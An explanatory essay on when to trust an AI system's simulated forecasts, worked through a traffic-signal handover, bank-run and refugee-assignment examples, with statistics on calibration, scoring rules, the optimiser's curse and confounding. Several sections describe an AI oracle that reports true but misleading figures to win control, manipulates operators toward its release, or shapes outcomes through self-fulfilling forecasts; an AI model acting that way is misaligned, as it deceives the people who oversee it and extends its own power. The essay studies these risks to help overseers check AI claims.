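# When to act on an AI's forecasts, and how to check its claims

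## An AI recommends an action because of what it has simulated

People choosing between two actions often want to know first how likely each is to lead to a good outcome. An AI system can estimate this by simulation. It runs a model of some part of the world many times under varying conditions and counts how often the outcome occurs. If it then recommends the action that did best in its runs, the person who asked must decide how far to believe it, even though she knows less about the subject than the system does and usually cannot repeat the runs.

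Researchers first discussed this problem under the name "oracle AI", which Nick Bostrom was the first to suggest, according to *Oracle AI*, a reference page on the online forum LessWrong. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined a superintelligent system whose only action is to answer questions, and concluded that even this narrow design was hard to control. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) explained why. Even if the system sits in a perfect box that lets out nothing but answers, people still read those answers and act on them. Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed that at least one possible answer would lead the operators to release the system, and that the system gains most from release, in which case it will give that answer. They called this assumption deliberately pessimistic, but the everyday version of the problem requires only that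 an answer can influence a decision.

### A city and its traffic signals

Suppose a city asks an AI system whether to give it control of the traffic signals. The system says yes, and reports that it simulated 10,000 futures and that in 92% of them fewer people died on the roads under its control than under the current arrangement. The council cannot check the simulations, but it knows that a yes would extend the system's control. The system therefore has a stake, which is anything that makes a forecaster better off if its audience acts one way rather than another.

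The system starts from a world model, its stored account of how drivers, pedestrians, weather and signal timings affect one another. It runs the model forward to produce 10,000 outcomes. Each outcome contains many details besides the number of deaths, including injuries, journey times, ambulance delays and the districts where crashes happen. The system selects a few figures from these outcomes and makes a recommendation. The councillors read the figures and recommendation and vote, and the city's drivers hear about the vote.

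The simulation may be wrong. If the model doesn't include pedestrians crossing against the light when they have to wait longer, none of the 10,000 simulated futures will include it, and running more won't help. With 10,000 runs, chance can shift the 92% by only about half a percentage point, but that margin doesn't account for differences between the model and the city.

The system may also choose what to report for its effect on the vote, without inventing anything. If two fewer people die in each of the good futures and thirty more die in each of the bad ones, the average change is 0.92 × (−2) + 0.08 × 30, or about half a death more per future. The handover then makes the roads slightly more dangerous on average, even though "fewer deaths in 92% of futures" is true. A better world model doesn't prevent this. If anything, it gives a system seeking approval more results to select from.

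Finally, the report may change the outcome it describes. Drivers who hear that the new signals are safer may drive faster, which would make the forecast wrong. A forecast can also make itself true. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of a start-up whose investors read the forecast of its success. Announcing a 10% chance makes the true chance 10%, and announcing 90% makes it 90%. Both answers are accurate once people have read them, so the system cannot choose between them on accuracy alone, and its choice will partly determine whether the company succeeds. Heitzig traces the debate about such predictions back to 1928.

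### Error, deception and incentive

Say the council hands over the signals and deaths go up. The wording of the report will not show whether it was mistaken or deceptive. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a language model that tells a user there is strong clinical evidence that a supplement treats anxiety. The user would read the same sentence in each of three cases. The model may lack the information and have filled the gap with something plausible. It may have contrary evidence available and agree with the user anyway, because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the user's false belief serves.

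Two recent definitions of deception disagree about whether hallucination (the fluent invention of facts) counts, though neither requires a conscious machine. Shi and colleagues count any output that systematically creates or maintains false beliefs. They class hallucination as "behavioral" deception, a lower grade than "strategic" deception, which requires evidence that the system selected the misleading output to advance an objective. In *AI Deception*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) call a signal deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that differs from the sender's own, acts reasonably on it, and by acting benefits the sender or could benefit it. This definition excludes hallucination because the sender gains nothing from it.

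The narrower usage suits the traffic case better because it distinguishes a bad model from a report chosen for its effect. It also suggests a test, which is to change what the system stands to gain while holding the facts fixed, and see whether the report changes. A mistaken report should stay the same, while a strategic forecaster, one that chooses its reports for their effects and not their truth, should change its report. Shi and colleagues list such comparisons among the main ways to measure strategic deception. They also found that all 50 benchmarks they surveyed tested for fabricated claims, but few tested for subtler forms of deception. 18% tested for omissions, and only three touched on true statements that mislead, as the 92% figure would.

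People disagree about whether deception requires an intention to mislead. Those who think it does may prefer to call all this misreporting, but the council is in the same position either way.

The word "incentive" also need not imply a mind. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) treats an incentive as a fact about an objective and the environment around it. In its diagrams, arrows run from a system's decision to the things it affects, and from those to the quantity that training maximises. One example is a program that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. Posts affect the user's opinions and opinions affect clicks, so the program can raise its reward by changing the user's opinions, even though its designers don't want it to. In the city, the arrows run from the report to the vote, and from the vote to the number of junctions the system controls. If training favoured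 versions of the system that ended up running more junctions, there is an incentive to influence the vote. It becomes an incentive to deceive if some misleading report would win the vote more often than the honest one. An incentive describes what would best serve the objective, but an actual system may never have found the misleading report. The incentive therefore gives the council a reason to check the report, but doesn't by itself prove anything about it.

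Such an incentive can take effect even if nobody rewards falsehood. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models on the sales pitches that simulated customers preferred. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91% to 1.43% in one model and from 2.28% to 2.41% in the other, although both models had instructions to stay truthful. These rates are small, but harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons across sales, election and social-media tasks and two training methods. Both exceptions came from one model, whose social-media posts contained less disinformation after training.

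An AI that aims only for accuracy can also have an incentive to influence events. In an Alignment Forum post, Rubi and Johannes point out that an oracle judged by its predictive accuracy benefits from a more predictable world, and could use its answers to bring one about. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) reaches the same result for a question-answering system rewarded for correct answers.

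Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, want to prevent an AI from having a stake in the outcome. They blame ordinary training for creating one, because models learn to imitate human writing and may pick up human drives from it, and developers then reward outputs for their effect on the people who rate them. They propose a "disinterested" predictor, whose training never depends on what its predictions bring about once people use them. They acknowledge that it could still be wrong because of too little data, bad starting assumptions or too little computing power, so the council would still have to worry about errors in the world model. The design is also unfinished, since the step that sorts the training data into facts and mere claims exists only as a list of requirements.

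### The terms of a forecast

A forecast is a stated probability that a described event will happen, such as a 57.5% chance that fewer than forty people die on the city's roads next year. A conditional forecast is the probability of the event if someone takes an action or some condition holds, such as 76% if the city hands over the signals. A causal forecast is an estimate of how much the action itself changes the probability. For example, the handover might raise it from 55% to 60%.

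These example figures can all be correct at once. Suppose that the city has a full road-safety budget in half of the possible futures and a reduced one in the rest. With a full budget, the chance of fewer than forty deaths is 80% with the handover and 75% without it. With a reduced budget, it is 40% and 35%. Suppose also that the city hands over the signals in nine out of ten well-funded futures and in one out of ten of the others. Among futures with a handover, the chance is then 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%, and among futures without one it is 39%. Half of all futures include a handover, so the plain forecast is the average of the two, 57.5%. Most of the 37-point gap between 76% and 39% comes from the difference in budget. To isolate the effect of the action, Everitt and colleagues use the standard notation do(X = x), which means setting X to a value from outside, so that it no longer depends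 on whatever normally determines it. When the handover is set this way, the chance is 60% with it and 55% without it. The council needs that 5-point difference, but a system could report the 76% and the 39% instead without saying anything false.

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as its stated probabilities imply. If it assigns 70% to each of a hundred events, about seventy of them should happen. Calibration describes a whole record, so a forecaster with a stake in the outcome might keep a good record on harmless questions and misreport on an important one.

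The Brier score of a single forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 92% scores (0.92 − 1)² = 0.0064 if the event happens and 0.92² = 0.8464 if it does not.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster expects to score best by reporting its real belief. If a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely and reports 70%, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it reports 90%, its expected score worsens to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. The only penalty for exaggerating is this difference of 0.04, so a system that gains more than that from the exaggerated report (in whatever units its training uses) does better to exaggerate. The rule also assumes that the report doesn't affect the event. *Incentivizing honest performative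 predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) examines how the incentive to be honest changes when the report does affect the event.

### What a yes is worth

A statement is first of all evidence that someone made it. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that declares its product safe. The declaration shows that the company made it, but whether the product is safe is a separate question. When the system answers yes, how much the council should change its opinion therefore depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable that answer is if it is true than if it is false.

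Suppose the council initially puts a 50% probability on the claim that the handover would make the roads safer. An honest adviser with a good but imperfect model says yes in 90% of the cases where the claim is true and in 10% of the cases where it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9. By Bayes' rule the council multiplies its odds by that ratio, so a yes moves it from even odds to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%.

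Suppose there is an even chance that the adviser says yes regardless. If the claim is true, the council hears yes with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95. If it is false, the probability is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55. The ratio drops from 9 to about 1.7, and the council should end up about 63% confident in the claim. This can easily reverse the decision. If a mistaken yes would be three times as bad for the city as a mistaken no, the council should hand over the signals only if its confidence is above 75%.

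| Chance that the adviser says yes regardless | Likelihood ratio of a yes | Belief after a yes | Belief after a yes if the honest adviser never errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 90% | 100% |
| 10% | 4.8 | 83% | 91% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 63% | 67% |
| 100% | 1 | 50% | 50% |

The last column shows that doubt about the adviser's motives limits what better simulations can achieve. With an even chance of an automatic yes, a flawless world model raises the council's confidence only from 63% to 67%.

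Unlike a yes, a no is equally strong evidence however likely an automatic yes is (short of certainty), because only the honest adviser ever says no. It lowers the council's estimate from 50% to 10%. Advice against the adviser's own interest is therefore stronger evidence than advice in favour of it.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different numbers in this calculation. Forecasting tournaments and benchmarks help estimate the 90% and the 10%, which describe how often a system is right when it has no reason to misreport. Controlled experiments, in which researchers know the truth and vary the reward, help estimate the chance of an automatic yes. Mathematical results can show which ways of rewarding a forecaster leave it a reason to misreport. Outside evidence, such as crash records from a neighbouring city that changed its signals earlier, bears directly on the claim itself. The AI neither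 produced nor selected this evidence and could not alter it, so the AI's motives don't affect it.

The most direct evidence of whether the forecast is right is what happens on the city's own roads, and the council gets that evidence only if it accepts the AI's recommendation. Likewise, in the formal model of advice in *The Confidence Game* (2026), the user observes the outcome only if she delegates the task to the AI. The council could get around this by handing over a few junctions first, as long as the system has no reason to run them differently from the rest.

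## Why an honest simulation can still mislead

Even if the city's AI system has no stake in the vote and reports everything it found, its recommendation can still be wrong. The simulator may differ from the city, the search for a good plan may have chosen one that looks good only because of the simulator's mistakes, and small errors may grow over the simulated years. The city's records may also not show what a handover would do. All of these problems have remedies, but the remedies are partial and have drawbacks.

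### Sampling error and model error

The chance error in the 92% is already small. If the runs are independent, the standard error of a proportion p after n runs is √(p(1 − p)/n). Here that is √(0.92 × 0.08/10,000), or about 0.3 percentage points. The figure would typically move by about that much if the system ran the same model another 10,000 times.

Suppose flaws in the model typically put the figure off by 10 points. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so with a sampling error of 0.27 points, the total error is √(10² + 0.27²), or 10.004 points. A million runs would reduce it to 10.000.

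Statisticians call a model misspecified if no setting of its adjustable parameters reproduces the real process. In the formal version given in *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a model is misspecified if, for at least one action, even the best-fitting setting predicts a distribution of consequences that differs from the true one. More data brings the model closer to that setting but can't remove the difference.

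A misspecified model can also do well on accuracy tests. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) give an example in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, shown here with numbers filled in. Suppose a signal controller has a dial that runs from 0 to 1. The benefit to the city rises steadily to 100 as the dial goes from 0 to 0.99, then falls to zero by the time it reaches 1. An analyst has unlimited data from every part of the dial and fits a straight line through the origin. The line has a slope of 99.5, and its typical error is less than 6 points. But because the line never turns down, it predicts the highest benefit, 99.5, at a setting of 1, where the real benefit is zero.

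The remedy is to compare the model's predictions with observations that its builders didn't use. The council could ask for simulated crash rates in a neighbouring city and check them against police records. This takes time, and the records cover only arrangements that someone has already tried. In the dial example, the test would also need to focus on the last 1% of settings, because an average over the whole dial hides the problem.

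### The optimiser's curse

A system that recommends one signal plan has usually compared many. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied why the estimate for the option that looks best tends to be too high. Suppose that 100 plans have no real effect on road deaths, and that the estimated reduction for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The largest of 100 such errors is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, so the best-looking plan will appear to reduce deaths by about 12.5 percentage points on average.

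The overestimate grows with the number of plans, but more and more slowly. The table's figures for up to ten options are Smith and Winkler's, as reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019). The figure for 30 comes from a textbook, as quoted in the LessWrong post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

| Plans compared, all with no real effect | Average gain shown by the best-looking plan, in standard deviations | The same if errors have a standard deviation of 5 points |
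|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 |
| 30 | about 2 | about 10 |
| 100 | about 2.5 | about 12.5 |

This can happen even when some plans are better than others. The system picks the plan with the highest estimate, so that estimate is at least as high as the one for the plan that is truly best. The chosen plan's true value is at most as high as the best plan's. So the chosen plan's overestimate is at least as large as the error in the best plan's estimate, and that error averages zero if the individual estimates are unbiased.

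The optimizer's curse weakens when the plans' true values differ, but less than Smith and Winkler first thought. Their *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced a column of results after a reader, Tim Nieman, pointed out an error in the simulation model. For three plans whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22. Running the original simulation for longer would have made its estimate more precise without correcting the error.

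Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is a view of how large real effects tend to be before seeing this analysis. Suppose the real effects of signal plans average zero and have a standard deviation of 2 points. Their variance is then 2² = 4, the variance of the errors is 5² = 25, and the variance of the estimates is 29. Only 4/29 of that variation comes from real effects. If both distributions are normal, the best guess for a plan is its estimate multiplied by this fraction:

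12.5 × 4/(4 + 25) ≈ 1.7 points.

The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, which leaves roughly an 18% chance that the plan does harm. The council can make this correction without knowing how many plans the system compared, because the formula doesn't use that number.

If all the estimates are equally noisy, this shrinkage leaves their order unchanged. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the optimiser may be choosing the right plan and only overestimating its gain. The council would still need to know that the expected gain is 1.7 points, not 12.5, before it decides whether the handover is worth the money. The order can also change when some estimates are noisier than others. An estimated gain of 4 points with an error of only 1 point shrinks to 4 × 4/(4 + 1) = 3.2, which puts that plan ahead of the one with an estimated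 gain of 12.5.

The prior is hard to choose, as Ben-Haim and several commenters on the LessWrong post point out. If real effects had a standard deviation of 10 points instead of 2, the same estimate would shrink only to 10. The council could base this figure on measured results of earlier signal changes, but there may be few for a new kind of controller.

Another remedy is to evaluate the winning plan again with a second model trained on separate data. This works against random noise, but not against errors that both models share. In the dial example, fitting a second line to fresh data would produce the same line and the same prediction of 99.5.

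Bastani and colleagues also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, to see how large a false gain a model can produce in a realistic case. Several countries have used prediction models to send refugees where they are most likely to find work, and published evaluations report employment gains of 22–75%. In the simulation, the chance of a job depended on the refugee and on the city, but not on the match between them. With every city full, no assignment could raise the expected employment rate. Bastani and colleagues trained models on 33,000 synthetic refugees, then used the same models to assign 1,000 more and estimate the benefit. The estimated gains were around 60%. Models retrained on random resamples of the same data also estimated gains that didn't exist.

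Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't prove that the real programmes fail. One of the original teams has since developed estimates of its gains that don't rely on a predictive model. But relying on a model is common. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported the benefit of an optimised decision, 53 used a model to evaluate it, and 35 of those had used the same model to choose the decision.

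Bastani and colleagues recommend evaluating a new policy on past cases in which chance determined the assignment. The evaluator counts only the refugees who happened to go where the new policy would have sent them, and weights each one by the inverse of that assignment's probability. This gives an unbiased estimate but discards most of the data. If each refugee was equally likely to be sent to any of 43 cities, only about 23 of 1,000 would count. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes choosing policies partly by how clearly such a test could confirm their benefit. This means accepting a lower expected gain for more confidence that the gain is real.

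### Planners that search a learned model

Many AI systems learn a world model from data and then search it for good actions. A planning program proposes sequences of actions, the model predicts where each one leads, and the program keeps the sequences with the best predicted outcomes and tries variations on them. The optimiser's curse applies here across thousands of options, and the search can move towards actions whose outcomes the model predicts wrongly.

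Simulated data can drift further from real data as a run gets longer, as *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) explains. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) limited this drift by starting each simulated run from a situation in the real data and stopping after a few steps. Their method needed less real experience to learn than earlier model-based methods did.

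The fault persists in recent models. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested a published world model on a task in which an agent must get through a door between two rooms. The planner sampled 300 action sequences in each round and built the next round from the best 30. The researchers carried out the planner's current plan after every round to see whether it worked. The success rate was 56% after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted results kept improving. The final plan at round 30 failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

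How often this happens depends on the model, the task and the planner. Tian and colleagues tried thirteen combinations. In seven, the final plan failed on 14–68% of the problems that had been solved earlier in planning. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

The model's own predictions didn't help much in identifying which of its plans would fail. On the door task, the predicted cost separated failing plans from successful ones with a score of 0.51, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Tian and colleagues tried other measures on two tasks, and none scored above 0.63. For the council, a system's confidence in its recommended plan is therefore weak evidence that the plan will work, because the search has already selected for high confidence.

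There is also a mathematical reason to expect such mistakes. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that actually performs better. Suppose a planner can adjust its policies continuously, for example by changing the probability of each action. Then, except where every policy does equally well, any model that doesn't reproduce the true ranking exactly must rank some pair in the wrong order. This holds even if the planner considers only near-optimal policies. The proof covers systems with finitely many states and actions, and it doesn't show that a given planner will find the reversed pair or that the loss will be large.

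Tian and colleagues' fix uses a small separate network to infer which action would lead from one predicted state to the next. The planner then penalises plans whose actions don't match the inferred ones. The share of plans that succeeded after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 76%, and planning took at most about 3% longer.

Other researchers keep the search close to familiar actions. *Back on Track* (2026) samples actions near the one an existing controller would take, and reports that this reduces exploitation of the model but doesn't eliminate it. The restriction also makes the planner less likely to find a good plan unlike anything in the data.

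A third approach lets the planner fail and retrains the model on the failures. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) proposes a version of this, and *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) tests the approach on a simulated robot arm that had to move a cube. One world model predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the grasp missed. Retraining on the planner's own attempts made that error much rarer. With a second world model, success on the harder version of the task rose from 66.6% to 84.8%. A missed grasp does almost no harm in a laboratory, but a city would have to collect its failures on real roads.

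### Errors that grow with the horizon

Each step in a simulation starts from the result of the previous one, so errors carry forward. A model's forecast for next week can therefore deserve much more trust than its forecast for ten years from now.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calculates how far ahead a planner can safely look. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces when it predicts the next step. Let ε be the size of disagreement that the user can tolerate, where a disagreement means that the model prefers one plan by more than ε and reality prefers the other by more than ε. The safe horizon is

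H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]/2.

If δ is 1% and ε is the reward of one perfect step, H is 11 steps. For H to reach 101 steps, δ has to fall to 0.01%, so looking about ten times as far ahead requires a model with a hundredth of the error.

In a chaotic system the requirement is much stricter. A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially until they are as large as the system allows. A simple example is to take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop any whole-number part and repeat. Starting from 0.1000, the result after ten steps is 0.4. Starting from 0.1001, it is about 0.5. The difference of 0.0001 has doubled ten times, to about 0.1, and within a few more steps the two sequences no longer resemble each other.

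Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every three days. Forecasters must then halve the error in their initial measurements to keep the forecast useful for three more days. They must halve it ten times to gain thirty days, and since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, they need measurements about a thousand times as precise. An AI with better equations or more computing power depends on the same thermometers and road sensors. Errors in the equations also add new error to the forecast at every step, so even perfect measurements wouldn't keep it useful indefinitely.

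This rules out detailed predictions more than predictions of averages. Nobody can say months ahead whether it will rain on a particular afternoon, but it is easy to predict that London will be colder in January than in July. In some physical systems, small differences grow so slowly that chaos hardly matters, which is why astronomers can date eclipses centuries ahead. In the city, a driver who leaves home ten seconds later may avoid a crash, so no simulation can name the junction and date of next year's collisions. The annual total can still be fairly predictable. If the expected number of deaths is 40 and they occur independently, the count will fall between about 28 and 52 in 19 years out of 20. Even a perfect model could not narrow that range, so one year's deaths would be a poor test of the model.

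It is less clear how far ahead social questions can be forecast, because nobody has equations for calculating how fast errors double. The number of children starting school in three years is predictable because those children have already been born. Which political party will govern in thirty years may depend on a scandal or an illness that no data yet reflect. Many long social forecasts probably fail instead through model error, when something appears that the model never included, such as electric scooters for a traffic model built in 2010. Model error can spoil predictions of averages too. Evidence about long forecasts is also scarce, because researchers have to wait for the outcomes.

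The usual remedy is to start many runs from slightly different conditions and report how widely the results spread. Once the spread is as wide as the range in the historical record, the simulation adds nothing to past frequencies. The system's 10,000 futures can show this spread if they vary the right conditions, but any error in the model affects all of them. The council could also rely only on forecasts for the next few months and ask for new ones as data come in, but it would then learn little about slow effects, such as people moving house because their commute has changed.

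### Actions outside the data

A model trained on records is most reliable for actions that those records contain. If the AI has controlled at most twenty junctions at a time, the records contain no direct evidence of what happens when it controls every junction in the city and a delay in one district can spread to all the others.

The records may stay incomplete even after the system takes over. Xu and colleagues describe a self-confirming situation in which an agent's wrong model leads to actions that produce only data consistent with that model. Suppose the AI's model wrongly predicts that longer crossing times for pedestrians cause more crashes. The system never tries longer crossing times, so it never collects the data that would correct the prediction, and the model could fit everything the system observes for years while still being wrong.

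The remedy is for the city to experiment by sometimes using settings that the model rates as worse. If the model is right, people wait longer or face more danger during the experiment. The council can limit this harm by starting with small changes, but small changes give less evidence about the effects of large ones.

### From a conditional forecast to a causal one

A conditional forecast can mislead even with plenty of data on the right actions. In the earlier road-safety budget example, it exaggerated a real benefit, but it can also make a harmful action look helpful. Suppose a city has 100 quiet junctions and 100 busy ones, and cautious officials gave the AI control of 90 quiet junctions and only 10 busy ones. Suppose also that AI control raises injury crashes by 10% at both kinds of junction.

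| | Yearly crashes per junction under AI control | Yearly crashes per junction under the old signals |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet junctions | 2.2 (90 junctions) | 2 (10 junctions) |
| Busy junctions | 11 (10 junctions) | 10 (90 junctions) |
| Average over the junctions in each group | 3.08 | 9.2 |

A system that learned from these records could truthfully report that junctions under AI control have about two-thirds fewer crashes. This is correct as a conditional forecast, because junctions the AI controls are likely to be quiet. But it has the wrong sign as a causal forecast, because AI control increases crashes. If the AI took over all 200 junctions, they would average 6.6 crashes each, compared with 6 if it controlled none. Traffic volume is a confounder, meaning something that affects both whether the action is taken and the outcome.

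The council can remove the confounding by comparing quiet junctions with quiet ones and busy ones with busy ones, then weighting the two results by how common each kind is. A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten uses elections as an example. Voters may throw out a government because the economy is bad, and the economy may then stay bad under the winners even though they didn't cause the problem. The post suggests that an AI could approach a causal forecast by adding many background variables, such as the state of the economy, to a conditional forecast. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for human forecasters but manageable for an AI. According to the post, at least one company does something like this, but no study has measured how well it works.

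The calculation takes little computing power, but the data may not support it. The city has 200 junctions, so most of the 1,024 combinations would contain none, and the model would have to fill them in by extrapolation. The method also fails if an important variable is missing, for example if officials chose junctions where they had noticed careful drivers and nobody recorded that. Finally, the analyst has to leave out variables that the handover itself changes. If the new signals cause crashes by raising speeds, comparing only junctions with equal speeds hides the harm.

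In a computer game, researchers can observe a decision's causal effect directly by loading a saved game, changing that decision and playing again as often as they like. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, is using Freeciv, an open-source version of the strategy game Civilization, to test AI forecasters on causal questions. The test can show whether an AI distinguishes causal from conditional questions, but not whether its model of a real city is accurate.

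A city can't be reset and rerun like a simulation, but it can choose at random which junctions the AI controls first. Random choice removes any systematic link between AI control and traffic volume or other confounders, including those nobody has thought of. The main drawback is how long the test takes. If the city expects forty road deaths a year, split evenly between two halves of its junctions, and the AI raises deaths by 10% in the half it controls, the expected difference is two deaths a year. Chance alone typically moves the yearly difference by about 6.5 deaths, so it would take about 42 years for the harm to reach twice its standard error.

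The council could count injury crashes instead. With the figures in the table and an even lottery within each kind of junction, it should expect 660 injury crashes a year in the AI's half and 600 in the other. Chance alone would typically shift the yearly difference by about 35, so the council could probably detect the gap of 60 with two years of data. It would then have to assume that whatever changes injury crashes changes deaths in the same direction, and watch for drivers who avoid the new signals and crash at the old ones. Assigning whole districts by lottery reduces that second problem but leaves fewer units to compare, which lengthens the trial again.

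## Forecasts that change what they predict

Suppose a regulator publishes an AI system's estimate of the chance that a bank will fail this year. The higher the estimate, the more depositors withdraw their money. This is a performative forecast, meaning that publishing it changes the probability of the event it predicts. Even if the system has complete information about the bank and its depositors, the correct estimate still depends on which estimate it reports.

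Let f(p) be the probability of the event once people read a forecast of p. A fixed point is a forecast that is still correct after people react to it, meaning f(p) = p. If small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the true probability, at least one fixed point exists. There may be several, as with the start-up whose prospects follow its investors' expectations. If people react abruptly, there may be none. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of officials who order social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a wave of Covid-19 is above 50%. If distancing always prevents the wave and nothing else does, a forecast above 50% leads to no wave and any other forecast leads to a wave, so every forecast is wrong.

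### A bank that fails because of the forecast

Suppose the bank's chance of failing is f(p) = 0.05 + 0.9p, where p is the forecast the regulator publishes. The chance is 5% if the regulator publishes 0%, and 95% if it publishes 100%. Solving p = 0.05 + 0.9p gives p = 0.5, so 50% is the only forecast that stays correct once depositors have read it.

If the true probability is q, a forecast of p has an expected Brier score of

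q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is the penalty for inaccuracy. The term q(1 − q) is the part that even a perfect forecaster has to accept. It is largest for an event with a 50% chance and zero for a certain one. Normally a forecaster can't change q, so its best report is q itself. Here q = 0.05 + 0.9p, and the expected score works out as

0.25 − 0.8(p − 0.5)².

| Published forecast | True chance of failure | Penalty for inaccuracy | Unavoidable part | Expected Brier score |
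|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |
| 25% | 27.5% | 0.0006 | 0.1994 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 72.5% | 0.0006 | 0.1994 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |

Lower scores are better, so the honest forecast is the worst one the system could make. A forecast of 100% is off by only five points, because the depositors' reaction makes it nearly true. It scores the same as a forecast of 0%, so scoring for accuracy does not favor the forecast that spares the bank. If the bank were slightly weaker, with f(p) = 0.06 + 0.9p, the 100% forecast would score 0.04 and the 0% forecast 0.06. The system would then get its best score by forecasting 100%, which would raise the bank's chance of failure to 96%.

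The regulator would have trouble noticing, because if the system gave a hundred such banks a 100% chance of failure, about 95 of them would fail and its calibration would look excellent. A different scoring rule wouldn't help much. The logarithmic score, another common proper rule, penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily, but it only moves the best reports to about 1% and 99%.

Few forecasts have as much influence as this one. If the fixed point is 50% and each extra point in the forecast adds less than half a point to the true probability, the honest forecast has the best expected Brier score. When the fixed point lies elsewhere, even influence this weak can make the best-scoring forecast differ from the honest one. For example, if a forecast of p makes the true probability f(p) = 0.525 + 0.25p, the honest forecast is 70%, but the best-scoring forecast is 80%, which makes the true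 probability 72.5%.

### The general result and its limits

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that this problem is typical. For every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only the honest report is optimal when forecasts don't influence the outcome), and for any fixed point strictly between 0% and 100%, some pattern of reactions makes a different report score better. This holds even if people's reactions are weak enough to leave only one fixed point. They also proved that if the reactions are drawn at random from a smooth range of possibilities, then with probability 1 no forecast strictly between 0% and 100% is both a fixed point and the best-scoring report.

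Near a fixed point, exaggerating a forecast slightly usually makes the event a little easier to predict. The gain from this is proportional to the exaggeration, while the penalty for inaccuracy grows with its square, so the gain is larger than the penalty when the exaggeration is small enough.

They also calculated how large the distortion can be. Let α be the most the true probability can move for each point the forecast moves. With the Brier score and a yes-or-no event, the best-scoring report p differs from the true probability by at most α × |p − 0.5|. If α is below 1, p differs from the fixed point by at most α/(1 − α) × |p − 0.5|. In the 70% example these limits are 7.5 points and 10 points, and the best-scoring report reaches both. In the original bank example, the second limit is 450 points, which rules nothing out because probabilities span only 100 points. A report can therefore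 be close to the true probability it creates but very far from the honest answer at the fixed point.

These results assume a forecaster that knows how people will react and picks the report with the best expected score. The user doesn't know the reactions, so she may not know α either. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated patterns of reaction, the best-scoring report was on average 0.10 away from the resulting probabilities and 0.15 away from the fixed point. All the simulated reactions were linear, so these figures are only a rough guide to other cases.

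*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists several ways AI systems could gain an incentive to influence outcomes through their forecasts, even though they usually learn from historical data, which their forecasts can't change. A system might search for the forecast with the best expected score. Economic competition might favour systems whose forecasts come true, however that happens. A system trained only on history might also behave differently once its forecasts affect outcomes.

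For yes-or-no events, a user who knows an upper limit on α can choose a scoring rule that brings the best report as close to honesty as she likes. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any such rule must make accuracy far more important at some probabilities than at others. If α is at most 0.5 and the tolerated error is 0.01, the rule they construct makes accuracy near two-thirds about 360 times as important as accuracy near one-half. They also prove that no rule can give the same guarantee for events with three or more outcomes.

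Changing how the system learns works better. Suppose it sets each new forecast equal to the failure rate that followed its last one. It takes that rate as given, so it never compares forecasts by the outcomes they would cause. If it starts at 20% for banks like the one in the table, its next forecasts are 23% and 25.7%, and after 22 rounds it is within three points of 50%. However, the method needs many similar banks, and when there are several fixed points it can end at a bad one. In a bank-run example with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, a system that starts at 59% moves to 10%, and one that starts at 61% moves to 90%.

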